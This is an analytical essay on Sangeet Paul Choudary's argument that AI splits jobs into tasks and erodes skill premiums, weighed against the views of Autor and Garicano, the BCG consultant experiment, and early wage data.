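# Sangeet Paul Choudary on the unbundling and rebundling of jobs and skills under AI

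## Who Choudary is and what it means to unbundle a job

Sangeet Paul Choudary is a business writer and adviser known for his work on digital platforms, companies such as Uber and Airbnb that make money by connecting buyers with sellers. In the past few years he has turned to how AI changes jobs. He argues that AI splits jobs into tasks, which then regroup around whatever has become scarce. On this view, many professionals will keep a job but no longer be able to charge extra for their skill.

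Choudary founded and runs Platformation Labs and is a senior fellow at the Haas School of Business in Berkeley, according to the BCG Henderson Institute's podcast interview *Reshuffle with Sangeet Paul Choudary*. He has also advised CEOs at more than 40 of the Fortune 500, according to CXOTalk's interview *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*. His best-known earlier book is *Platform Revolution* (2016), which he wrote with Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne. His book on AI is *Reshuffle: Who wins when AI restacks the knowledge economy* (2025). As its subtitle suggests, he is a strategist who wants to know who keeps the money after a technology changes an industry. He asks this about workers in much the same way as about firms.

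### From platforms to jobs

Studying platforms leads to studying jobs because a platform can create a market for one piece of a job. Choudary uses London's taxi drivers as an example in *Slow-burn AI*, an essay that draws on his work with the Future of Work Commission of the International Labour Organization (the UN's labour agency). The drivers' knowledge of the city used to keep amateurs out of the trade. Google Maps gave that knowledge to anyone with a phone, and Uber then built an app around the map that also found passengers and set fares, which left drivers with only the driving.

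This changed who competed with whom, which is a platform analyst's normal concern. A taxi driver who had spent years learning the streets now competed with every driver with a phone, in a single market that Uber ran. Choudary extended this concern to other kinds of work. In the Thriving on Overload podcast episode *Sangeet Paul Choudary and Ross Dawson debate AI* (2024), he said that a skill can be distinctly human and still earn no premium if plenty of other people can supply it.

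### A job as a bundle of tasks

Choudary starts from the idea that "every job is a bundle of tasks." Some of the tasks need special skill and some don't, but he holds that one person does them all because splitting them up and delegating them may cost too much.

Taxis illustrate that cost. Before the smartphone, a London driver had to steer, know the streets, find passengers, take the fare and help with the luggage. Knowing the streets is much rarer than being able to steer, and London's licensed drivers spend years memorising them for an exam called the Knowledge. In principle, a cab company could have hired a few expert navigators and many cheaper drivers. But a navigator would have had to sit in every cab or direct every driver by radio, and the expense would have cancelled out the saving, so one person did both jobs and the fare paid for both.

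Ronald Coase used the same kind of reasoning in 1937 to argue that companies exist because employing people is often cheaper than negotiating a new contract for every piece of work. Applied to a job, this means a task leaves the bundle when the saving from having someone or something else do it is larger than the cost of handing it over. That cost includes explaining the task, passing information back and forth, checking the result and paying for mistakes. To use invented figures, if separating navigation from driving would save £5 an hour in wages but guidance by radio costs £12 an hour, the job stays whole. Once a phone can give the same guidance for a few pence, splitting the job saves money. Choudary doesn't state this rule explicitly or put numbers to it, but his wording implies it.

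Unbundling separates tasks that people used to do together in one job, and rebundling regroups them into new jobs, workflows or products. Uber did both when it took navigation and the search for passengers away from drivers and combined them in an app. Choudary says Uber also took judgment about prices away from London's cabbies, but the city's transport authority sets the maximum metered fare for black cabs, so they had less of that judgment to lose. The law also still reserves street hails for licensed taxis, which shows that regulation, as well as cost, can hold a bundle together.

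Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, but Choudary argues that professionals have a new reason to worry. In The OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says that earlier machines needed a procedure that someone had already written down. Factories have such procedures, but a market analysis doesn't, because the analyst works out the steps along the way and decides what a good answer would look like. AI can now produce a decent market analysis anyway, so work that used to depend on what was in one person's head can be split up like any other.

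### The terms of the argument

Choudary defines automation as technology that substitutes for a worker on a task, and augmentation as technology that complements the worker. In his examples, scheduling software can take over a task entirely, while diagnostic software helps a doctor or radiologist reach a better diagnosis. In much of his work on jobs, he disputes the common assumption that automation is bad and augmentation is good.

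The same technology can automate a task and augment the person whose job includes it. A phone map automates the task of navigation, and it augments the driver, who can now find any address in the city. A good deal of confusion about AI and work comes from switching between describing the task and describing the job.

In *AI won't eat your job, but it will eat your salary*, Choudary defines the skill premium as the ratio of skilled workers' pay to unskilled workers' pay. If a skilled worker earns £30 an hour and an unskilled one £15, the premium is 2. If the unskilled wage then rises to £20 and the skilled wage doesn't change, the premium drops to 1.5, but nobody is poorer. So a falling premium does not by itself mean that anyone's salary has fallen, though the title suggests otherwise. A reader made a related objection in the comments under the essay, arguing that when productivity rises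 fast, purchasing power must eventually rise too.

Choudary also uses the term more loosely, to mean how much more a good consultant or doctor earns than a mediocre one in the same profession. Labour economists usually use it to mean the pay gap between graduates and everyone else. The two gaps can move in opposite directions, so evidence about one can't settle a claim about the other.

Commoditization makes workers or skills interchangeable, so they compete mainly on price. A constraint is the scarce thing that limits what a system can do, and people organise jobs around it. In the OSVerse interview, Choudary compares a copywriter with an auditor. AI may do much of the work of both, but regulation allows only the auditor to give the final signature on the accounts, which keeps that signature scarce.

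### The writings

Choudary develops these ideas in a newsletter called *Platforms, AI, and the Economics of BigTech*. His main writings on jobs are these:

- Between September 2023 and November 2024: "Slow-burn AI", which argues that augmentation is a bigger long-term threat than automation, and then "AI won't eat your job, but it will eat your salary", which turns the point into a claim about pay.
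- April 2025: four essays, one a week. "When answers get cheap, good questions are the new scarcity" came out on 6 April, *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will'* (2025) on 13 April, "The vibe coding paradox" on 20 April and "Humans as 'luxury goods' in the age of AI" on 27 April.
- 26 July 2025: *Reshuffle*, which extends the argument from jobs to companies and whole industries.
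- 31 May 2026: an online companion to the book.

The dates of the two earliest essays are inferred. "Slow-burn AI" treats a September 2023 Harvard Business School study of consultants as recent, and neither essay is among the newsletter's posts from 19 November 2024 onward. A 2024 blog post, jedi.be's *How AI Agents Rewire the Organization*, already quotes the essay about salaries.

Choudary's early essays follow a single worker whose skill is getting cheaper, but by the time of *Reshuffle* he thinks this focus is too narrow. He told the BCG Henderson Institute that AI changes how companies compete, that companies then have to reorganise, and that jobs shift in response. A worker could therefore lose a job even if AI performs its tasks badly, because the company no longer needs anyone in that position. He also now puts more weight on coordination, the work of getting separate people and systems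 to fit together. On this view, AI affects the bundle of tasks in a job partly by making it easier to hand work over, even where it doesn't do the task itself.

The companion site applies the method to the book itself. In *How to reimagine your work in the age of AI* (2026), the post that launched the site, Choudary describes a book as a bundle of claims, examples and frameworks in one fixed order. The site separates these and offers them as a map of linked concepts and as several reading paths. It's a neat demonstration, but it also shows how loosely he uses the word "bundle". He applies it to jobs, companies and books alike, though the cost of delegating tasks, which gave the idea its meaning in the taxi driver example, has no obvious counterpart in a book.

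Choudary argues from historical cases and other people's studies. The essays contain no formal model or original dataset. "The many fallacies" opens with the Maginot Line, France's fortifications from between the world wars, and "Slow-burn AI" draws on the chainsaw's effect on skilled loggers. He told The OSVerse that he relied on historical analogies because he wanted the book's concepts to remain useful after its examples from the AI of 2025 became dated. He has since been checking where the concepts do and don't apply for an updated edition, which he expected to publish later in 2026.

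A historical case can show that a job was split up and how, but not how often this happens, and a writer who picks cases with hindsight will tend to pick jobs that were split. The bundle model has a similar weakness. Unless someone measures the cost of splitting a given job, it is much easier to use the model to explain a split afterwards than to predict one.

In the post that launched the companion, Choudary promised a jobs index that would use market data to estimate how far specific jobs are being reshuffled. The first edition was due the following week. No published index has been found, and Choudary did not mention one when he described the companion site's concept map and reading tracks to The OSVerse after the launch. The index may be late, or it may have been published with little notice. Either way, there is no known method to examine and no known results to compare with the essays.

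### Three rival views

A common alternative view is that workers who learn to use AI will be safe. The future "belongs to those who embrace AI, not those who resist it", according to a commentary in Fortune (2025).

Another view is that most professional jobs will hold together. Its best support comes from the economists Garicano, Li and Wu, who distinguish strong bundles, jobs whose tasks are hard to separate, from weak bundles, whose tasks separate easily. *How AI is narrowing jobs, not eliminating them* (2026) explains the idea with the example of radiologists. They read scans, but they also interpret edge cases, talk to clinicians and sign off on decisions, so software that reads the scans has not necessarily replaced them. This view accepts Choudary's starting model but disputes how hard jobs are to split.

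Others expect human contact to keep its value. In Business Today's *You'll be jobless unless you do this* (2025), the investor Saurabh Mukherjea thinks that psychologists and care workers will probably earn more. Digital Planet (2026) summarises an essay in which Bhaskar Chakravorti counts authentic human presence among the things that make a job hard for AI to displace.

These views concern three different questions, so they have to be judged separately. When AI lets more people do a skilled task well, what happens to the pay of those who could already do it? When AI takes over part of a professional's work, does one person still do the rest, or is it split up too? Once AI has made other skills common, which will still be scarce and wanted by someone who can pay for them?

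## Why Choudary expects AI assistance to lower the pay for skill

When AI lets more people do a skilled task well, Choudary expects the people who could already do it to lose their pay premium. In "Slow-burn AI", he argues that assistance helps weaker workers most, so more people can do the job to a good standard. Platforms then match these workers to jobs and set their pay centrally. Meanwhile, the model learns from everyone who uses it, so its assistance improves and further lowers the barrier to doing the job.

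### Chainsaws and cabs

Choudary's first example is logging. Felling a tree with an axe took years of practice at the grip and the angle of the swing, and the chainsaw let people without that practice do nearly as well. Skilled loggers gained less from it because they were already good. Once almost anyone could log, skilled loggers could charge little extra. Choudary accepts that demand for logging rose for a while, but he thinks this effect soon faded. He gives no figures for loggers' wages before or after the chainsaw, so the example illustrates his idea but doesn't test it.

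Uber exposed London's cabbies to competition from amateurs with phone maps, and its app also assigned passengers to drivers. Cabbies who joined had to accept rides without knowing the destination and meet Uber's targets for acceptances and cancellations, while those who stayed out lost the passengers who had moved to the app. Either way, they lost much of their power to turn down bad work. Choudary expects workers to lose bargaining power in the same way wherever AI makes them hard to tell apart, because an algorithm can then set one rate of pay for all of them, close to the lowest that enough of them will accept.

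*Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compared American cities that Uber entered at different times. After Uber arrived, earnings in conventional taxi services fell by about 10% relative to cities without it, but the number of jobs did not fall. This resembles drivers keeping their jobs while losing the premium for their skill. However, the fall in earnings may have more to do with the loss of a legal barrier, because few American taxi drivers ever had to pass a test like London's Knowledge. The limit on taxi licences had largely kept their earnings up, and Uber got around it.

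### Skill absorption

Choudary expects AI to keep lowering the pay for skill because models learn skills from the people who use them, a process he calls skill absorption. A chainsaw doesn't learn from the logger, so it affected pay only once. When a doctor corrects an AI's diagnosis, the correction becomes a training example. The improved model lets less experienced doctors do the same work, and their use of it produces more examples.

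Choudary's main example is Ping An Good Doctor, a Chinese telehealth platform where doctors initially treated patients with help from AI. He writes that after several years of training, the model outperforms human doctors at many tasks. He doesn't say which tasks or cite a study comparing the two.

Choudary argues that a platform hosting the whole consultation captures the doctor's judgment about what to do for a particular patient, as well as the diagnosis, and that the same could happen in ordinary surgeries once they digitise their appointments. This is his answer to the common reply that cheap diagnosis will make that judgment more valuable. His argument seems plausible for common decisions with quick results. It is less convincing where the result takes years to appear or the patient goes elsewhere, because the platform then records what the doctor decided but not whether it worked.

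Choudary also stretches the term. He writes that Google Maps absorbed the cabbies' skill, but Google didn't learn London's streets by watching cabbies. It achieved the same result with map data, imagery and signals from ordinary phones. The distinction matters because professionals or their employers can bargain over records of their work only if a developer needs those records to build its model.

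When a tool absorbs a skill, demand for people with that skill may also fall. A traveller with satellite navigation can hire a car at the airport instead of taking a taxi, so taxi drivers face less demand as well as more competition.

### Four outcomes for a job

In the essay on salaries, Choudary allows that assistance doesn't always lower pay. He lists four things that can happen to a job bundle:

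| Outcome | What happens | Skill premium |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | AI helps, but the worker captures no extra value | Stays the same |
| Value migration | The worker gets more done or takes on higher-value tasks | Rises |
| Commoditization | AI takes over the value of the specialised task, or lets many more people do it | Falls |
| Eventual substitution | Data from users improves the model until it can do the task alone | Disappears with the job |

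Choudary thinks commoditization is very likely with generative AI and the status quo is less likely. He adds that extra competition lowers pay unless demand for the work grows or more value moves towards it, a condition his slogan about salaries leaves out.

How much a worker stands to lose depends on the source of their pay premium, and Choudary names three. A *skilling advantage* is being better at the task today, and it is the only advantage loggers lost to the chainsaw. A *learning advantage* is staying ahead by continuing to learn, as doctors and lawyers do throughout their careers. He considers AI unusual because it threatens this advantage too, since a model can learn from thousands of practitioners at once. He also expects AI agents to erode the *managerial advantage*, which comes from planning work and allocating resources.

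### The consultant experiment

Choudary relies on an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) for evidence that AI helps weaker professionals most. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 758 consultants who took part in the spring of 2023. Of these, 385 worked on product development. Each first spent 30 minutes developing an idea for a new drink without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. They then had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions about a new shoe, which ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. For this second task, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

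Human graders scored the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants with GPT-4 scored roughly 40% higher than those without it. Among the GPT-4 users, those in the lower half at baseline scored 43% higher on the shoe task than on the drink task, while those in the upper half scored 17% higher.

Choudary writes that the gap between the two halves shrank from over 20%, which he gives as "4.5 vs 5.2", to 4%. Probably the 4.5 is wrong and "over 20%" is right. A score of 5.2 is only about 16% above 4.5, and if the lower half had started at 4.5 and gained 43%, it would have finished at 6.4, ahead of the upper half's 6.1. The user-experience site UX Tigers gives the lower half's score with AI as 5.79, which implies a starting score of about 4.05. With a final gap of 4%, the upper half must have started at about 5.15, or 27% ahead.

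Later figures are smaller. The 2026 journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which had three graders for each answer instead of two, puts the average quality gain at 32%. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) still shows weaker consultants gaining more, with gains of 31% for the lower half and 11% for the upper half.

A bigger problem with the split is that it compares AI users with their own earlier scores and leaves out the consultants who worked without AI. On any short test, some people score in the lower half through bad luck and would have done better next time anyway, while some in the upper half were lucky and would have done worse. Both effects exaggerate how much AI narrows the gap, and splitting the control group the same way would show by how much. BCG adds that different people may have graded the same consultant's two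 tasks, so it used GPT-4's grades to compare the spread of scores between the tasks.

BCG also found that consultants did worse the more they changed GPT-4's draft, dropping about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% that their answer departed from it. Much of the levelling therefore came from consultants submitting similar answers written by GPT-4. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, compared this in his newsletter One Useful Thing to the arrival of the steam shovel, after which it no longer mattered how well a miner could dig. This supports Choudary's argument that skilled workers become easier to replace, but it fits poorly with his focus on augmentation, because a consultant who pastes in the model's answer has automated the task.

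The other 373 consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the introduction. GPT-4 is long out of date and a current model might solve the case easily, but the result still shows that levelling depends on the model being good at the task, and that professionals can't always tell when it isn't.

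### Who gains most

Later research is mixed on whether AI helps weaker or stronger performers more. The 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* compares its results with those of several other studies. In customer support, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found gains mainly among less skilled agents and almost none among the best. On law exams, the weakest students improved greatly with AI and the strongest did worse. But among small-business owners in Kenya, strong performers benefited from AI's advice and weak ones tended to do worse.

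One possible explanation is that a support agent or an exam candidate can hand over AI's answer almost unchanged, while a business owner has to work out which advice suits the business and then carry it out. People who are already good at running a business are likely to be better at both.

The BCG researchers gave people the tool and encouraged them to use it. But when use is optional, men and people who are confident with technology tend to take it up first, which can widen existing gaps even if the tool itself would narrow them.

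Choudary allows for two exceptions. Skilled workers may find new ways to use AI and move into new skills, or AI may develop in a way that favours them. The Kenyan result is a small sign that the second can happen. Yet in the same essay he calls commoditization "inevitable" when technology augments work, which is hard to reconcile with either exception.

### From better work to lower pay

All of this concerns the quality or quantity of work, while Choudary's conclusion is about pay. Suppose an expert earns £100,000 and a less skilled colleague £60,000, so the skill premium, the ratio of their pay, is about 1.67. If AI makes the colleague much more productive and employers bid the colleague's pay up to £80,000, the premium falls to 1.25 and the expert loses nothing. If employers instead decide that the colleague's work is now good enough and cut the expert's pay to £80,000, the premium falls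 only to 1.33, even though the expert has lost £20,000.

Which version happens depends heavily on how much more customers buy when the service gets cheaper. Suppose clients buy 1,000 contract reviews a year and each takes a lawyer ten hours, for a total of 10,000 hours. AI then cuts each review to five hours, and the price halves. Lawyers have less work than before if clients now buy 1,500 reviews (7,500 hours), but more if they buy 2,500 (12,500 hours).

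Even then, experienced lawyers may not earn more, because AI may let paralegals do the reviews and take the extra hours. Expert pay won't fall if demand grows at least as fast as the supply of people who can do the work. Choudary's condition about demand means the same thing, but he never estimates how fast demand or supply is growing.

Choudary does have an example against the idea that more work will protect pay. In the essay on fallacies, he argues that streaming led to far more recorded music and so to more work for session musicians, whom artists hire to play on recordings. But he says streaming also brought in less money per play, and session rates no longer justify the effort. He gives no figures for this either. The cause also differs from the one he fears with AI, because streaming didn't make instruments easier to play. The example shows that busier workers can earn lower rates,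 but not that a levelling of skill lowers them.

### Autor's opposite reading

The labour economist David Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, starts from almost the same premise as Choudary, that expertise earns a premium when it is both necessary and scarce. He also uses the example of the cabbies, and agrees that navigation apps made their knowledge unnecessary. But he contrasts them with air traffic controllers, whose expertise would be nearly useless without radar, GPS and two-way radio. Controllers earned a median of $132,250 in 2022, about four times as much as crossing guards, who also prevent collisions but need little training.

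Autor hopes AI will let people with middling qualifications take on work that now belongs to doctors, lawyers and other elite professionals. His model is the American nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900. Nurses and doctors created the occupation in the 1960s. Its rise depended on new training programmes, certification and a long fight with the doctors' lobby rather than on AI, though electronic records later helped.

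Autor and Choudary are to some extent describing the same change from opposite sides. If more people can do a doctor's work, nurses gain and patients pay less, but the doctor's skills become somewhat less scarce. Autor says AI could weaken the monopoly power of doctors and lawyers, so a doctor worried about Choudary's argument won't find much reassurance in Autor's.

Choudary and Autor disagree mainly about how many people AI will let into skilled work. Choudary expects the barrier to keep falling. Autor thinks AI mostly helps people who already have a foundation, and he gives the example of replacing an old fuse box himself with the help of a YouTube video. The video would help an electrician, but an amateur like Autor would be in danger if the wiring differed from what it showed. If Autor is right, AI will enable trained nurses, but not the general public, to diagnose illness. He also expects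 demand for healthcare, education and software to keep growing as they get cheaper, though he grants that farming's share of American jobs fell from about 35% in 1900 to around 1% in 2022.

Autor presents this as achievable but does not forecast it. He sees the devaluation of expertise as the real risk AI poses to workers, which is close to Choudary's warning.

His later paper with Neil Thompson, *Expertise* (2025), gives a way to tell the two situations apart. They studied how the tasks in American occupations changed over four decades. When automation removed the less expert tasks from a job, wages rose and employment fell, because fewer people were qualified for the remaining work. Wages fell and employment rose when it removed the expert tasks, because more people could then do the job.

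Whether AI takes the expert or the routine part of a job is a better guide to pay than whether it automates or augments the work, and it fits the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks. If AI writes a solicitor's routine letters and leaves the negotiations, the remaining work requires more expertise and should pay more. A translator left to proofread AI translations has a job that is easier to enter, so it should pay less. Choudary writes as if AI will usually take the expert part. That is true of taxi driving, where the expert part was navigation, but he doesn't show that it holds for most professional jobs.

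### What has happened to pay so far

Pay data since ChatGPT's release support Choudary somewhat for freelancers and much less for employees. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in affected occupations on a large online platform got fewer jobs and earned less after the release, and that those with strong track records fared no better. This case matches his full argument most closely because interchangeable workers already compete for the same clients on the platform.

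Among employees, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found essentially no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed Danish occupations up to 2024. In American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed ones, while pay had barely moved. The American result is nearly the reverse of Choudary's slogan, since young workers missed out on jobs rather than losing pay.

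It may be too early to see the effect Choudary predicts. Employers seldom cut the pay of people they already employ, so the premium for skill could shrink slowly through small raises and lower starting salaries. Choudary argues that most economic indicators would miss this because they measure "continuity, not commoditization". But ordinary wage records can show it if they cover experienced and inexperienced people in the same occupation for long enough.

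## How jobs are regrouped when a constraint disappears

Choudary's argument about pay assumes that people keep their jobs, but he also argues that a job can disappear while people still do its tasks. He thinks companies create jobs to solve coordination problems, because someone has to manage a particular set of decisions and handovers. When the problem goes away, the company no longer has that reason to keep the job.

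### What the slogan holds fixed

In the essay on fallacies, Choudary calls the saying "AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will" technically true but useless, because it leaves open which jobs it applies to and what the person using AI will do differently. He was harsher on CXOTalk, where he called it "grossly incorrect".

The saying pictures two people competing for one job in a company that otherwise stays the same. Choudary lists eight fallacies in this picture. They overlap a good deal, and they come down to six things that the saying wrongly holds fixed:

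| Held fixed | Choudary's fallacies | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Automation versus augmentation | A task can lose its value however well someone does it |
| The job | Static jobs; "me versus someone using AI" | The company may stop needing the role that people are competing for |
| The workflow | Workflow continuity | A redesigned process may skip the steps a worker has learned to speed up |
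| The tool | Neutral tools | A tool can move decisions from one group to another |
| The pay | Productivity gains; stable salary | Someone else may collect the value of the extra output |
| The firm | Stable firm | AI changes how the company itself is organised |

Choudary uses Excel as his example of a tool that isn't neutral. In the 1990s companies began to model decisions they had made by instinct, and people who had mastered spreadsheets gained influence over those decisions. This partly supports the saying he is attacking, since the people who learned the new tool gained power over those who hadn't.

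### Typists, ports and basketball

The typist is Choudary's clearest case of a job that ended while its main task survived. On a typewriter, a mistake could mean retyping the whole document, and every revision took more time, so companies paid for people who typed quickly and accurately. Word processors made mistakes easy to correct, so bad typing no longer mattered much and anyone could do the work. Typing became a small part of almost every office job, and companies no longer had enough reason to employ full-time typists.

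For example, suppose a ten-page report takes a typist 50 minutes to type and a manager 150, and goes through three revisions. If each revision means retyping everything, the typist needs 200 minutes and the manager 600. With a word processor, each revision takes either of them five minutes, so the totals drop to 65 and 165. Using a typist now saves 100 minutes instead of 400. A manager who composes at the keyboard also avoids writing the draft by hand and explaining the corrections to someone else.

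Easy access to guidance made it worthwhile to take navigation out of the London taxi driver's job, while easier editing made it worthwhile to put typing back into the manager's. Choudary treats both as the same kind of reshuffling, but the difference matters to specialists. Splitting a job may create more work for people who do only one part of it, but people who do only one task lose work when that task becomes part of everyone's job.

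Choudary says typists were wrong to expect that learning to use a word processor would keep them safe, but he gives no dates or employment figures. A typist who retrained and then worked for another twenty years would have made a sensible choice, even if the occupation eventually declined.

Choudary uses container ports to extend the argument from one job to a whole workplace. Dockworkers worried that cranes would replace them, but containers also changed which ports were important, and Liverpool lost business while Singapore grew. He told CXOTalk that the larger effects came after trucks, trains and ships adopted a standard container. Shipping became reliable enough for manufacturers to buy parts from distant suppliers, so factory jobs moved too.

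Basketball is a milder case. Teams used to have five fairly fixed positions, until analysts showed that three-point shots were more efficient than mid-range ones and that spreading players out improved the offense. Players kept their skills but took on more fluid roles. A team still has to put five players on the court, though, so the example doesn't cover what happens when an employer needs fewer people.

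### Risk and coordination

Choudary expects that if AI removes one constraint, another will appear elsewhere in the system. In an interview on the banking podcast Breaking Banks, he named scarce skill, risk and coordination as the constraints that jobs form around. He expected there to be good jobs in managing risk and coordinating complex systems.

Choudary's example of risk is the anaesthetist, which he used with CXOTalk and says is also in the book. He says machines do every task in the operating room, and the anaesthetist earns a high salary by managing the risk to the patient. This overstates the automation, since anaesthetists still put in breathing tubes by hand. They also need years of training and a licence. Autor's crossing guards also manage risk but earn far less than air traffic controllers. Responsibility for risk probably pays well only when few people can take it on.

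Coordination is harder to assess because Choudary describes two opposing effects of AI on it. He calls AI "coordination infrastructure" that makes it easier to share information and organise decisions, which should make human coordinators less scarce. But he also thinks AI creates new coordination problems, for example when a marketing team speeds up and the sales team can't keep pace. Coordination stays valuable only if AI creates more of this work than it removes, and he doesn't estimate either amount.

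Choudary also divides jobs into those above the algorithm, held by people who build, train or improve it, and those below, held by people who take their assignments from it. At Uber, data scientists work above the algorithm and receive company shares, while drivers work below it. Choudary expects many professionals to end up below the algorithm once AI has made them interchangeable.

His evidence for this in office work is a single account, retold in an interview, from a reader who worked in online advertising. She told him that skilled people in her field had trained algorithms that then took over allocating work, which left the people with less control. Her account doesn't fit his definition very well, because these workers trained the algorithm and still ended up below it. Owning the algorithm, or being hard for its owner to replace, seems a better test than having helped train it.

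### Why the coordinator may keep the gains

Choudary expects the gains from faster work to go mostly to whoever coordinates it. His main example is Shein, an online fashion company founded in China. He told CXOTalk that Shein finds small trends in social media data, turns them into designs and orders runs of 50 to 100 units from a network of factories. It then orders more of what sells.

Suppose one factory cuts the cost of making a dress from $5 to $4. If many other factories can do the same, they compete for Shein's orders until the price falls close to $4. The factory is more productive but earns little extra. Choudary connects this to the economist David Ricardo's theory of rent, in which the owner of the scarcest asset collects the gain. In farming that was land, and in Shein's business he thinks it is control over what the factories make and when. An analyst who works faster with AI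 likewise earns little extra if the employer can easily hire another analyst with the same software.

Choudary writes that companies like Shein capture almost all the value that faster garment workers create, but he gives no figures for profits or wages. He also leaves out shoppers, who may get much of the gain through lower prices. Shein's power over a factory depends on the factory having few other buyers. If the factory could sell just as easily through a rival such as Temu, Shein would have to offer better terms.

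### Can agents do the regrouping?

Until now, people have decided how to divide work between jobs. Choudary thinks AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps, could take over some of these decisions because they can make choices and allocate resources towards a goal. Unlike a spreadsheet, an agent could in principle split up a project, assign parts to people or other agents, and combine the results. This is a large part of a manager's job, which is why he expects agents to erode managers' advantage.

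Choudary thinks people will still have a role. In the CXOTalk interview he predicted that jobs would split between "sensors", who spot new opportunities, and "executors", who work with AI to act on them. He expected sensors to earn much more, because he thought AI couldn't detect early signs of change.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed between those months, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

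The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

The researchers' jobs have clearly changed. More than two thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, so much of their work now resembles supervising a small team. But the success rates cover tasks that researchers had already defined and chosen to delegate, so high rates can't show that agents can divide up a project unaided, let alone redesign anyone's job.

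The report's interviews are more informative. Researchers criticised the agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. Choudary's division between human sensors and AI-assisted executors may already be changing.

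The Rundown AI also describes a case from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy it. A company might once have divided the diagnosis, repair and testing between people.

Garicano's reasons for expecting people to keep making such decisions have little to do with how capable AI is. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, he argues that managers settle matters that no contract or procedure covered in advance, such as whether the electrician or the plumber goes first when both need the same wall on the same day. Colleagues accept a decision they dislike partly because the manager is accountable for it, and an AI agent can't be sued. He allows that AI could acquire this standing, but the courts, registries and licences that support human managers took centuries to build.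 His argument applies more strongly to the final decision than to the work around it, since one accountable manager could sign off on plans that agents had drafted for twenty teams.

### Strong and weak bundles

In the main rival to Choudary's account, what happens to a job depends on how hard its tasks are to separate. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do that task alone and leave the person with the other.

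In a weak bundle, AI takes over one task and the person's job narrows. Workers are then at risk if lower prices don't increase demand much. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work but the person still provides the whole service, which protects jobs and the workers' share of the revenue.

Silicon Continent gives three traits that strengthen a bundle, one of which is unpredictable demand. Wu studied a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years and still needed human agents to notice what customers weren't saying outright. Routine calls could turn into delicate ones, and a senior manager thought constant switching between AI and people would cost too much.

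Tasks also belong together when doing one improves another. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. The last trait is that it is hard to tell who contributed what. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, banks and regulators still want to know whom to hold responsible when the document is wrong.

Accountants and bookkeeping clerks show the difference. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their employment will grow 5% through 2034, while employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall 6%. Garicano argues that this is because recording transactions, the clerk's work, separates easily, while an accountant applies tax law to a particular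 client, signs the audit and carries the legal risk.

The comparison fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The growth figures are forecasts, and many accountants never sign an audit. Garicano also doesn't measure how much would be lost by separating the tasks in either job. The same gap weakens Choudary's model.

His figures on travel agents cover a change that has already happened. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment fell more than 60% from its dot-com peak. The remaining agents moved towards planning personalised trips for a fee. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. This is almost the opposite of keeping a job and losing the premium, although part of the increase may be due to lower-paid agents leaving.

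Choudary and Garicano agree that a list of tasks AI can do is a poor guide to which jobs will disappear, and both see value in bearing responsibility. They differ over what could end a job. Garicano asks whether someone can separate the tasks cheaply while customers still want the service. Choudary also asks whether the organisation still has the problem the job was there to solve. Typists fall outside Garicano's two-task model because other people started doing the typing, rather than a machine taking it over and leaving typists with the rest of the job.

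They also differ on pay, but less than it first appears. A strong bundle prevents AI from taking over part of a person's job, but AI can still help less experienced people do the whole job. Garicano himself expects nurse practitioners with AI support to handle cases that used to need a doctor. The workers as a group could then keep their share of the revenue while the most skilled among them lost their pay premium, as Choudary predicts.

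A strong bundle can also put junior jobs at risk. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) presents a model in which protecting a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For instance, an accountant who keeps control of the accounts may use AI for the ledgers and stop needing a clerk.

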